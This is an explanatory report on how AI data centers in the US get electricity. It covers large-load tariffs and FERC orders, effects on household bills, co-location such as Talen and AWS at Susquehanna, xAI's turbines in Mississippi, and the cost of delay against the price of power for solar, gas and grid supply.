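In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved a new rate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting in January 2027. These customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60 percent of their contracted generation capacity. A customer that contracts for 300 MW but draws only 100 MW would pay for 255 MW of transmission and distribution and 180 MW of generation. AEP Ohio's tariff also has an 85 percent minimum, for up to 12 years.

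Such a tariff costs little for a company that fills its campus but a lot for a speculator. It also makes overbooking expensive, which should bring requests closer to real demand. Its weakness is that the minimum charge ends after year 14 unless the customer signs again, while a power line lasts for decades.

#### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 MW or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that it controls the site, disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in the state, and contribute to the cost of its connection.

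The law also requires large users that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid company cut them off in an emergency, before or along with other customers. When power supplies are nearly exhausted, ERCOT can require a site to run its backup generators if they have enough capacity. A campus that wants to take power directly from an existing plant needs a separate review. The legislature left many details to the Public Utility Commission and told it to reconsider how the state divides transmission costs among customers.

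### The federal rulemaking

States have long controlled how power users connect. On October 23, 2025, the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to write a national rule for loads of 20 MW or more. His draft principles included standard studies, deposits and withdrawal penalties, and faster treatment for loads that can cut their use. Large users would pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. FERC's legal authority to issue such a rule was doubtful from the start. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026, according to a docket summary by ACEG (2026), a group that campaigns for more transmission.

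On June 18, instead of writing the rule, FERC separately ordered each of the six regional operators it regulates to defend or change its own rules on large users. The orders themselves changed no tariffs and left out regions without such an operator, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also left out ERCOT, because its grid is almost entirely separate from the rest of the country's. In the order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW instead of 20 MW. It also faulted PJM for lacking a standard agreement that makes large users bear the costs and risks of upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

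PJM's original deadline was August 17 (FERC 2026, follow-up order), but operators could ask for up to 90 more days. By November 19, five operators had filed proposals (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

PJM's proposal is the most ambitious. It would study power plants and large users together, and cut the projected study time from two years to one. Developers would have to show earlier that they had money and were ready to build. PJM (2026) has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that one enormous queue would instead slow both new plants and new customers. PJM expects to save time by removing duplicate studies, but it has no results yet. Even if the change saves a year on studies,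 it would not shorten a three-year wait for equipment.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National rule on large-load connections | None; FERC has kept the docket open |
| PJM's combined one-year study | Proposed in November |
| PJM's new transmission services for campuses beside power plants | FERC set rates and terms in June and told PJM to file further changes |
| Faster studies and interruptible service in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains | Approved |
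| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force |
| Virginia's minimum payments | Approved; start in January 2027 |
| Virginia's charge for dedicated lines | Ordered in July |

The FERC orders also protect deals that customers have already negotiated, so a developer close to signing has little reason to wait for the new rules.

### Effects on household bills

A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' rates. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 20 TWh, an average of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A campus then buys another 5 TWh. If connecting it adds $100 million a year to the network's cost, the average falls to 4.4 cents. If it adds $400 million, the average rises to 5.6 cents. The break-even point is $250 million, when the new sales cost the same 5 cents per kilowatt-hour as the old ones. The added cost tends to be below that point where the grid has spare capacity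 and above it where the grid is full.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that growth in demand tended to hold down average retail electricity prices across the states from 2019 to 2024, because utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales.

Virginia's legislative audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under the rates then in effect. It also warned that serving their growth would require so many new power plants and lines that a typical Dominion household could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. That would add roughly 9 to 25 percent to the household's July 2025 bill of $149.92 (Virginia State Corporation Commission, 2025). The two findings can both be true because the warning was about a future grid with no spare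 capacity.

PJM may already have reached that point. Its wholesale power costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the months of 2026 that its independent market monitor had reviewed by August, and data center load made up 9 percent of the total (Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). That 9 percent is about $5 billion and the total rose by about $18 billion, so on the monitor's figures data centers account for at most 29 percent of the increase. A September study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also cites retiring plants and slow construction of new ones as causes.

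Demand forecasts can raise electricity bills before any data center is built. PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, so households pay for plants to be available for data centers that may never open. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

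Connection charges and minimum payments protect households from paying for unused wires. They do much less to limit the price of power, which rises for everyone when supply is short. Regulators are therefore also asking whether new data centers should bring their own generation or agree to switch off at those times.

### Flexible connection

Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most plants and lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. With a flexible connection, a campus agrees to draw less power from the grid when capacity is short, and in exchange the grid company connects it before all the upgrades are finished.

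*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, 2025) estimates how much new load the grid could admit if that load cut its use when demand is high. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover about 95 percent of the US peak. For each area, it adds a constant new load and calculates how much energy that load would have to give up to keep total demand below the highest seasonal peak the area had already served. It limits the energy given up to a set share of what the new load would use at full power all year.

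| Energy given up | New load admitted | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of a percent equals 22 hours a year at zero power, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial. The 76 GW is more than the 59 GW of continuous new load worldwide that the IEA's projection to 2030 implies.

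Those figures measure spare generation, not room at a particular site. The Duke team left out transmission limits, which delay many campuses in Northern Virginia. They also assumed that an area able to meet its old peak could meet it again in any hour of the same season, although plants close for repairs in mild months. New data centers have used up some of the room since 2024. With those caveats, the finding is strong. Much of the country's shortage lasts for a few dozen hours a year, and a campus can cover those hours with batteries or generators, or by slowing a training run.

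Evidence that AI computers can make such cuts is encouraging but small in scale. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle, NVIDIA and the local utility in Phoenix, reduced the power of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs at an acceptable speed. The same year Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. The unplanned transfer of 3.9 GW in July 2026 showed that data centers can leave the grid very quickly, but grid operators need them to do so gradually and on request.

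Grid operators have begun to sell interruptible connections. The Southwest Power Pool offers them to large users for up to seven years, and PJM's November plan includes an interim service for customers waiting for upgrades. PJM had earlier tried to require large users to accept power cuts if they did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Most of the other proposals filed in November deal with flexible use, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, or clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

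Before accepting a connection that lets the grid operator limit its power, a developer needs to know the maximum hours of cuts allowed each year, how much notice the operator gives, and when the service becomes firm. A campus with a written limit of 85 partial cuts a year can plan around them. Without a limit, the cuts could become longer each year if grid upgrades run late and neighbors' demand keeps growing.

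## Building beside a power plant

A developer who cannot wait for the utility to provide a grid connection can build the campus beside a power plant, or build a new power plant beside the campus. Most of the electricity then never crosses the grid, so the campus needs a smaller grid connection or none. It still needs a source of backup power for when the plant stops, which the grid would otherwise provide.

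| Arrangement | Who supplies backup | Who pays for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Beside an existing plant | The plant's other units, the seller's other plants or the grid | The campus, if it takes grid service. Otherwise other customers pay for lines that the campus may still rely on |
| New gas generation on site | Spare turbines, diesel generators or the grid | The campus, for the grid power it reserves; nobody if it is islanded |
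| Solar and batteries on site | Batteries overnight, generators in cloudy weather | The same as for gas |
| In a region that wastes wind or solar power | The grid's other power plants | The campus through ordinary charges, plus other customers where the state spreads the cost of lines |

### An existing plant: Amazon at Susquehanna

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania has two reactors of about 1,260 MW each. Talen Energy, which owns 90 percent of the plant, developed a data center campus next to it. In March 2024, Talen announced that it had sold the 960 MW campus to AWS, along with a long-term supply of power from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024).

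The campus took its power "behind the meter", directly from the plant before the electricity entered the grid. An agreement that FERC accepted in 2023 allowed the campus to take 150 MW from each reactor. Talen had to install equipment that would disconnect the campus if the reactors stopped, so that it could not draw power from the grid.

In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase in the data center's load from 300 to 480 MW. Its engineers had found that 480 MW would not materially affect the grid, but anything larger would require upgrades. The new terms allowed one reactor to back up the other, but only with PJM's permission each time and without automatic switching. Two large utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), objected. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides.

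#### Did the campus shift costs to other customers?

Exelon and AEP estimated the shift at up to $140 million a year. They calculated what a 480 MW customer running almost constantly would pay under the rates of the local utility, PPL, about $34 per MWh. Constellation and Vistra, which own nuclear plants elsewhere, replied that PPL was building nothing for the campus, so its other customers' costs would not change. PPL also thought the estimate was too high.

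The $140 million is money the campus would not have paid, not a cost it would have caused. Other customers' bills would not have risen when the campus expanded, but those customers would have kept paying for the existing lines without its help. Whether that is unfair depends on how much the campus uses the grid.

The utilities argued that the campus used the grid constantly. A nuclear plant needs outside electricity to operate, and it usually runs at steady output, so other plants would have to adjust to changes in the campus's load. The campus would also depend on the grid for reserves and for restarting after a blackout. When a Susquehanna reactor stopped unexpectedly in November 2023, the campus apparently kept running. Talen's subsidiary answered that the campus had no right to grid power and that drawing any by accident would breach the agreement.

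The utilities had the better case on this point. When one reactor is out and the other backs up the campus, the power it supplies there no longer reaches other customers. PJM's independent market monitor called a fully isolated campus an "illusion". But the utilities also had a financial interest. Constellation pointed out that they earn a return on new transmission lines, and that other customers would pay most of the cost of upgrades for a data center on the ordinary grid.

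#### The refusal and the new contract

FERC rejected the amendment 2–1 on November 1, 2024. It ruled that PJM had not justified departing from its standard terms, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The existing 300 MW arrangement could continue. According to FERC, the dispute went to a federal appeals court after a rehearing in 2025.

In June 2025, before the court ruled, Talen signed a new 17-year contract with AWS for up to 1,920 MW, four times the amount FERC had refused. The plant sends its output into the grid, PPL delivers it, and AWS pays the full transmission and distribution charges. AWS can use the power at any of its Pennsylvania sites. If a reactor stops, Talen can supply the campus from its other plants. Talen planned to move the original 300 MW to this arrangement during a refueling shutdown in spring 2026.

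The contract calls for 840 to 1,200 MW by 2029 and the full amount by 2032. If AWS takes less than an agreed minimum, it has to cover part of Talen's loss. Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume, or about $83 per MWh if the campuses run constantly. Utility Dive reports that the plant produced power for less than $24 per MWh in 2024, which helps explain why owners of old reactors want such customers.

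Susquehanna is still the main example of co-location, but its new contract relies on a normal grid connection. The nearby campus gets its power over a short route from a seller with spare plants, but it no longer avoids the charges or studies that other large users face.

### The new rules for co-location in PJM

In February 2025, FERC opened an inquiry into whether PJM's tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms, dealt properly with co-located users. In December it ruled that the tariff was too unclear, because local transmission owners were treating similar projects differently. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) gives the full ruling. The order requires PJM to offer several kinds of service. For a 500 MW campus with its own plant, they would work roughly like this:

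- **Ordinary network service.** The grid stands ready to supply all 500 MW. The campus pays for 500 MW, even if its own plant usually covers them.
- **Interim service.** The campus gets network service early, but PJM can cut it until the necessary upgrades are finished.
- **Firm contract demand.** The campus reserves a smaller amount, such as 100 MW, and must never draw more than that from the grid.
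- **Non-firm contract demand.** The campus can draw an agreed amount only when the grid has room.

The last two options help a campus that can limit its use of the grid. If a 500 MW campus limits itself to 100 MW from the grid, PJM plans for only 100 MW and may need fewer upgrades. The campus then has to be able to shed 400 MW when its own plant stops.

FERC also rejected PJM's old rules for users with their own generators. These users subtracted their on-site output from their demand, so PJM's planning did not fully account for them, according to the law firm Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. States still decide how the charges reach retail customers. State laws on who may sell electricity still apply, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In some states, a plant owner may therefore be unable to sell directly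 to a campus next door.

FERC set rates and terms for the new services on June 18, 2026, and extended them to users with their own generators. It postponed deciding whether to add a "grid reliance" charge for campuses that take little or no grid power. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) notes that Commissioner Chang supported waiting for experience with the services but warned that such campuses could leave other customers paying for transmission, which was also the issue in the Susquehanna dispute.

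FERC issued a separate order that day on large users in general. Consumer advocates from five states complained that it did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### New gas generation on site

Building a new plant avoids taking power from an old one. Speakers at an industry conference in September 2026 described on-site generation as moving from emergency backup to permanent supply, according to Vincent (2026), in *Power First*. In the United States the fuel is usually natural gas, and there are three main kinds of machine:

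| Machine | Typical size | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Gas to run 1 GW for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | about 42% | 190 million cubic feet |
| Small gas turbine, often based on a jet engine | 15–60 MW | about 38% | 210 million cubic feet |
| Combined-cycle plant, which also makes steam from the turbine's hot exhaust | 400 MW or more | about 57% | 140 million cubic feet |

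Small machines waste more fuel but start quickly, and some arrive on trailers. A combined-cycle plant burns a third less gas than small turbines but takes about three years to build, not counting the wait for its main turbine.

By late 2025 the three largest makers of large gas turbines, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, were taking orders for delivery around 2029 and 2030. A company that orders one now may get power no sooner than it would from Dominion. The shortage already affects funded projects. *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review* (Howland, 2026) describes how turbine backlogs led the developer Advanced Power Services to ask for changes to a $2 billion plant that PJM was studying on a fast track. PJM thought an exception would be unfair to other developers, and FERC refused it in July.

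**Fuel.** The small turbines in the table burn 210 million cubic feet of gas a day, more gas than a million American homes use on an average day. A short branch from a large pipeline may be enough, but only if the pipeline has spare capacity. Pipeline companies sell firm capacity and cheaper interruptible capacity, and they cut off interruptible customers first, usually on cold days when homes need heat. A new interstate pipeline needs FERC's approval and a right-of-way, so it can take as long to complete as the power line it replaces.

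**Air permits.** Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the owner of a large new plant must get a permit before construction, install the best available pollution controls, and show that the plant will not push local pollution above national limits. In areas that already exceed the limits, the rules are stricter and the owner must also offset the plant's emissions with cuts elsewhere. Mobile engines come under separate rules and do not need this permit.

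### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to open its Memphis data centers quickly. At its first site it ran portable turbines before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. For its second data center, Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the number later reached 57. Neighbors filed a separate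 lawsuit over the noise, which they say is almost constant and makes them lose sleep.

The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, arguing that its gas turbines in Mississippi were an unpermitted power plant. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon, but the court refused on October 19. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss, so the case continues. She ruled that the turbines do not qualify as mobile sources. She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise but said the court was not bound by its view (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

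#### How much the turbines pollute

The lawsuit alleges that the site could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That would probably make it the largest industrial source in the Memphis area, which already fails national smog standards, according to *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported an alleged figure of more than 5,000 tons. Scaling the first estimate from 27 turbines to 57 gives only about 3,600 tons, so the larger estimate must also rest on different assumptions.

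The 1,700 tons are what the turbines could emit, and their actual emissions may differ. Spread over a year at 495 MW, that is about 0.8 pounds per MWh, roughly what a turbine emits without a catalyst to clean its exhaust. A catalyst cuts emissions to about a tenth of that. The *Agreed Order* from MDEQ, the Mississippi regulator, describes emission controls that can meet the standard for permanent plants, but it relies on the manufacturer's specifications. Continuous measurements at the exhaust stacks would settle much of the argument.

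The lawsuit seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At the earlier figure of $13 million a day for a one-gigawatt campus, the buildings and servers for a 495 MW campus cost about $6.4 million a day over five years. Fines alone may therefore not persuade a company to wait for a permit. The plaintiffs have also asked for an order to switch the turbines off, which would do far more damage.

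### Solar and batteries on site

A solar farm needs no fuel pipeline, and a developer can buy panels and batteries without joining the queue for turbines. The farm's size depends on the worst weather, because an off-grid campus uses as much power on a dark winter day as on a bright one.

In a 2024 blog post, Austin Vernon modeled a 100 MW data center running on solar panels and batteries. The data center uses 2,400 MWh a day. He assumed batteries that could run it for 18 hours, enough for a night but not for a second cloudy day, so the panels had to produce 2,400 MWh even on the gloomiest day of the year. In San Antonio, a megawatt of panels produced only about 0.57 MWh on that day, so the data center needed 2,400 ÷ 0.57, or about 4,200 MW of panels.

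| City | Panels with no generators | Panels with some generator backup |
|---|---|---|
| Yuma, Arizona | 1,773 MW | 526 MW |
| Tucson, Arizona | 1,477 MW | 583 MW |
| El Paso, Texas | 3,017 MW | 606 MW |
| San Antonio, Texas | 4,216 MW | 851 MW |

Larger batteries can carry power from sunny days to cloudy ones, but they must be sized for the longest cloudy spell. If the panels produce exactly enough on a normal day, three days at a quarter of normal output would leave the campus short by 1,800 MWh a day, or 5,400 MWh in total. At Vernon's price of $350 per kilowatt-hour, the extra batteries would cost $1.9 billion and sit unused for most of the year. Diesel generators for the full 100 MW would cost about $80 million.

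Generators are therefore the cheaper way to cover rare bad weather. In his second column, Vernon assumes that they supply about 1 percent of the year's electricity, which looks too low. His published code calculates their share from the panels' output on the 50 gloomiest days, but it should use the shortfall on those days. Correcting this gives roughly 5 percent in San Antonio, or about 440 hours a year at full power. Generators that run that often need an air permit for regular use. Vernon also used weather data for a typical year, but a real decade will include worse weeks.

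Another option is to slow the computers down on the 10 to 20 worst days. Vernon calculates that buying 1 percent more computers to make up the lost work would cost less than buying generators. Slowing down suits training better than running a chatbot, which has to answer users on cloudy days too.

Vernon estimated that the Yuma system, with generators, would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt of data center after a tax credit. Congress has since ended that credit for solar farms that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they open by the end of 2027. A one-gigawatt version would need about 5,300 MW of panels, which would cover about 50 square miles at six acres per megawatt. The desert Southwest has room for that, but most places near large cities do not.

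### Regions that waste wind or solar power

A campus in a windy or sunny region with a congested grid can use power that would otherwise go to waste. But the surplus varies with the weather, so a campus could not run on it alone.

Shutting down on windless days to avoid expensive power would also lose far more money than it saved. At $50 per MWh, electricity for a one-gigawatt campus costs $1.2 million a day, while its buildings and servers cost $13 million a day, even when idle. The campus will normally run all the time and buy grid power when the wind drops, so gas plants elsewhere act as its backup.

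A campus in such a region can also contract to take power directly from a wind farm next door and draw the rest from the grid. It pays grid charges for the connection it reserves. The wind farm can sell power to the campus when the grid's lines are full. Since most of the backup still crosses the grid, the arrangement saves money on energy but does little to shorten the wait for a connection.

### When the plant stops

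Generation on an alternating-current system has to match consumption from second to second. When a generator stops, the others slow down, and protective equipment soon starts cutting off customers or other generators to prevent damage. PJM can absorb the loss of a 1,260 MW reactor, which is less than 1 percent of its summer peak. A campus disconnected from the grid and relying on a single generator would lose power if that generator stopped.

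During AI training, thousands of chips pause and restart together, so the power load can jump within a second, faster than a turbine can respond. Sites without a grid connection need batteries to smooth these jumps, even if they never use solar power.

An islanded site also needs spare generators. Suppose a campus needs 1,000 MW, and each generator is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

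| Generators | Total capacity | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 MW | 1,000 MW | 5,600 |
| 24 of 50 MW | 1,200 MW | 52 |
| 26 of 50 MW | 1,300 MW | 2 |
| 3 of 500 MW | 1,500 MW | 64 |
| 4 of 500 MW | 2,000 MW | 4 |

Using many small turbines reduces the spare capacity a campus needs, and losing one more turbine than planned removes only 5 percent of the campus's power. That partly makes up for their extra fuel use. But the calculation leaves out failures that affect every turbine at once. A loss of gas pressure would stop all 26. In February 2021, severe cold in Texas froze gas wells and equipment, and power plants ran short of fuel when customers most needed electricity.

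Many companies with their own generation still want a grid connection. It replaces some of the spare generators and supplies power during maintenance or a fuel failure. It also lets the owner sell surplus power and preserves the buildings' value if the turbines wear out. The campus may need only 100 or 200 MW from the grid, which a utility can often provide sooner than a gigawatt. The grid company may cut off that supply first in an emergency, as Texas now requires for new large users, so the campus still needs enough generation of its own for its most important work.

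### How this step goes wrong

An existing plant can sell its output to a data center without anyone building a replacement. Talen has committed about three-quarters of Susquehanna's capacity to AWS, so other customers in PJM will need power from somewhere else. PJM's market monitor linked forecast data center growth to a $9.3 billion rise in revenue in one capacity auction. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, wants new data centers to bring new generation, which a PJM plan rejected by FERC would have encouraged.

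Co-location itself does not cause this shortage, because a data center on the ordinary grid also uses existing plants, without a contract that names them. A deal's effect on the shortage depends on whether it adds supply. Talen and Amazon are considering raising Susquehanna's output and building small reactors, but Talen expects the small reactors to take 11 to 15 years.

Local opposition may also block a project. In February 2026, all three commissioners of Montour County, Pennsylvania, voted against rezoning farmland for a data center near Talen's 1,504 MW gas plant. Residents had raised concerns about electricity prices and the environment. Talen still plans to sign a one-gigawatt data center contract for 2028, according to S&P Global.

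A late turbine can leave a finished building full of chips without power. The developer can reduce that risk by securing a delivery slot before it orders the servers. It can also choose several small turbines over one large one, so that part of the campus can open if some arrive late, and ask the utility for a small or interruptible connection as a fallback.

Developers usually cover such a gap with rented turbines, which tend to stay. At Southaven, the state's permit exemption depended on each turbine staying less than a year, but the fleet tripled in that time. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines to replace the 27 unpermitted ones, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The NAACP and two other groups have also appealed that permit. A campus that opens on temporary power cannot easily stop using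 it, because switching off the turbines means switching off the computers. The permit for the permanent turbines took about seven months, so a developer that applies when it buys the land could have its permit before the building is ready.

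## Putting a price on delay and comparing sites

A solar farm, a gas plant and a grid connection deliver power at different prices and on different dates, so a planner needs to measure price and delay on a common scale. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the cost of a company's electricity to the value of the computing it loses while it waits for power.

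They modeled a campus of 100,000 H100s, an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip. With cooling and a safety margin, the campus needs a power supply of about 131 MW. At each of 4,317 points across the continental United States, they designed the cheapest system of each of these kinds that could carry the full load in at least 99 percent of hours:

- **Grid connection.** The campus waits for its connection, then buys power at the state's average industrial price.
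- **Islanded gas plant** with diesel generators as backup.
- **Solar panels and batteries with alternating current (AC).** Inverters turn the direct current from the panels into AC, and the servers turn it back.
- **Solar panels and batteries with direct current (DC).** The whole campus runs on DC, which saves the inverters and some of the energy lost in conversion.

The estimate for solar is 24 months to build, based on industry experts and an earlier study. A gas plant takes about four years, because the turbine takes three years to arrive and almost a third of the construction has to happen after that. The wait for a grid connection ranges from 2.5 to 4.75 years, depending on the state.

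### The cost of electricity alone

Levelized cost is the lifetime cost of a power supply divided by the lifetime energy it delivers, with both discounted so that later years count for less. Newkirk and colleagues use a discount rate of 7 percent over the panels' 25-year life. The grid is usually cheapest on this measure, at 5 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in most states. Power for 100,000 GPUs in southeastern Colorado costs 17 cents from a gas plant, 29 cents from DC solar and 37 cents from AC solar.

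The worst weather determines the price of solar power, as in Vernon's model. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. One design for southern California needs 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries to run a 65 MW campus. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt campus would need about 6,900 MW of panels.

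DC power costs an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour less than AC, a saving of about 18 percent. Gas power gets cheaper as plants get larger. Plants of 10 to 20 MW produce it at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 14 cents at a plant for 500,000 GPUs in Colorado.

### Adding the value of lost computing

The speed-adjusted cost uses the same formula with one more term:

speed-adjusted cost = (lifetime costs + value of computing lost before power arrives) ÷ lifetime energy delivered

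All the terms are discounted. Newkirk and colleagues value lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the price of renting an H100 in May 2025. For the campus they modeled:

100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion a year

The table applies the formula to the Colorado site, in cents per kilowatt-hour. The grid row is an estimate that combines Colorado's industrial price with the waiting cost of gas, because the grid and gas both take four years.

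| Power supply | Wait | Levelized cost | Added by the wait | Speed-adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 29 | 44 | 73 |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 37 | 44 | 82 |
| Grid connection | 4 years | about 8 | about 109 | about 117 |
| Islanded gas plant | 4 years | 17 | 109 | 126 |

Delay matters more than the price of power because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about one kilowatt-hour and earns $2.40 every hour. Paying 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour would take a twelfth of that income, while an hour without power loses all of it. If the solar farm took three years instead of two, its speed-adjusted cost would rise by 27 cents, almost as much as the electricity itself costs.

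The same reasoning applies to how reliable the power supply should be. Raising the share of hours with full power from 90 to 99 percent adds computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and in nearly every climate the extra panels and batteries cost less than that. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only about a tenth as much value, which did not cover the cost anywhere.

Across the whole map, DC solar had the lowest speed-adjusted cost at 85 percent of locations and the grid at the other 15 percent. Gas almost never had the lowest cost, because places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid power too. When Newkirk and colleagues shortened the assumed time for a gas plant to three years, DC solar still had the lowest cost at 55.6 percent of locations, gas at 35.2 percent and the grid at 9.2 percent. These percentages count all land equally, whether or not companies want to build there,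 so empty land in Nevada counts as much as a Dallas suburb.

### Why the grid wins in East Texas and Maine

Grid power is the better choice only if its price plus the cost of the extra wait is less than the cost of solar power. An extra year of waiting costs a little under 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In the model, a grid connection in Texas takes three years, one year longer than solar, and grid power costs 5.5 cents. Solar therefore has to cost less than about 32 cents to compete. DC solar costs 27 cents in the Permian Basin, in the west of the state, so it beats the grid there. East Texas is cloudier, and solar there costs too much to compete. The grid is also the better choice in Georgia, where the wait is the same and the price of power is nearly the same.

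The grid also beats solar in Maine, thanks to a short wait rather than cheap power. Power there costs 12 cents, but the 2.5-year wait is the shortest in the country, and the extra half-year of delay adds only about 13 cents. Solar would have to cost less than about 25 cents to beat that, which is hard in one of the least sunny states. Upstate New York gets about as little sun and has cheaper power, at 7.8 cents, but solar is the better choice there because the wait for the grid is 4.5 years.

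These results depend on a single waiting time for each state, which is too coarse for assessing a real site. In the model, the Permian Basin has the same three-year wait as Houston, although the Permian's main new power lines are not due until 2031.

### A year of delay against a transmission line

A one-gigawatt campus is 7.6 times as large as the one in the model, so it would hold about 763,000 H100s and forgo about $16 billion in rent for each year without power. A 300-mile, 765 kV line costs about $1.6 billion at the unit costs in *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV and HVDC Bulk Transmission*. That price is realistic for the Great Plains, where the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell (2025) reports a plan for a 293-mile line at $1.7 billion. The campus would earn enough rent to cover the whole line in about five weeks and its own $640 million share in about two. At the higher cost per mile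 of the lines approved in Texas, covering the whole line would take nine weeks.

An AI company could therefore afford the whole line, but its money would do little to speed up permits and construction.

### Objections that could reverse the ranking

#### Rental revenue is not profit

Newkirk and colleagues treat $2.40 as a minimum, because a company that cannot earn that much from a chip could rent it out instead. This holds for chips the company already owns, but a company that has not yet bought its chips also postpones paying for them.

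Repaying the $24 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus over five years at 7 percent interest takes $5.9 billion a year, or 88 cents per GPU-hour. That leaves about $1.50 of the $2.40 for electricity, staff and profit, or about $1 if the servers cost twice as much.

The choice between solar and the grid depends heavily on the value of a GPU-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculated the value at which a company would be indifferent between DC solar and the grid, and the median across all locations is $1.61. At $1.50 the grid would beat solar in more than half of the country, and at $1 solar would win only in the sunniest regions. Delay would still be expensive, because even at $1.50 a gigawatt campus would lose $10 billion for each year of delay, six times the price of the line.

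A smaller correction also reduces the estimated loss from delay. The model ends every project in the same year, so a campus that opens late never makes up the missed time. If it opened a year late and also closed a year late, it would recover some of the value. At a 7 percent discount rate, a dollar earned 25 years later is worth 18 cents today, so the loss would shrink by less than a fifth.

#### Chips can be bought later or used elsewhere

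Waiting time that all the options share largely cancels out when they are compared, so only the gap between their opening dates counts. The method therefore does not assume that a company would buy 100,000 chips and store them for four years, which no company would do.

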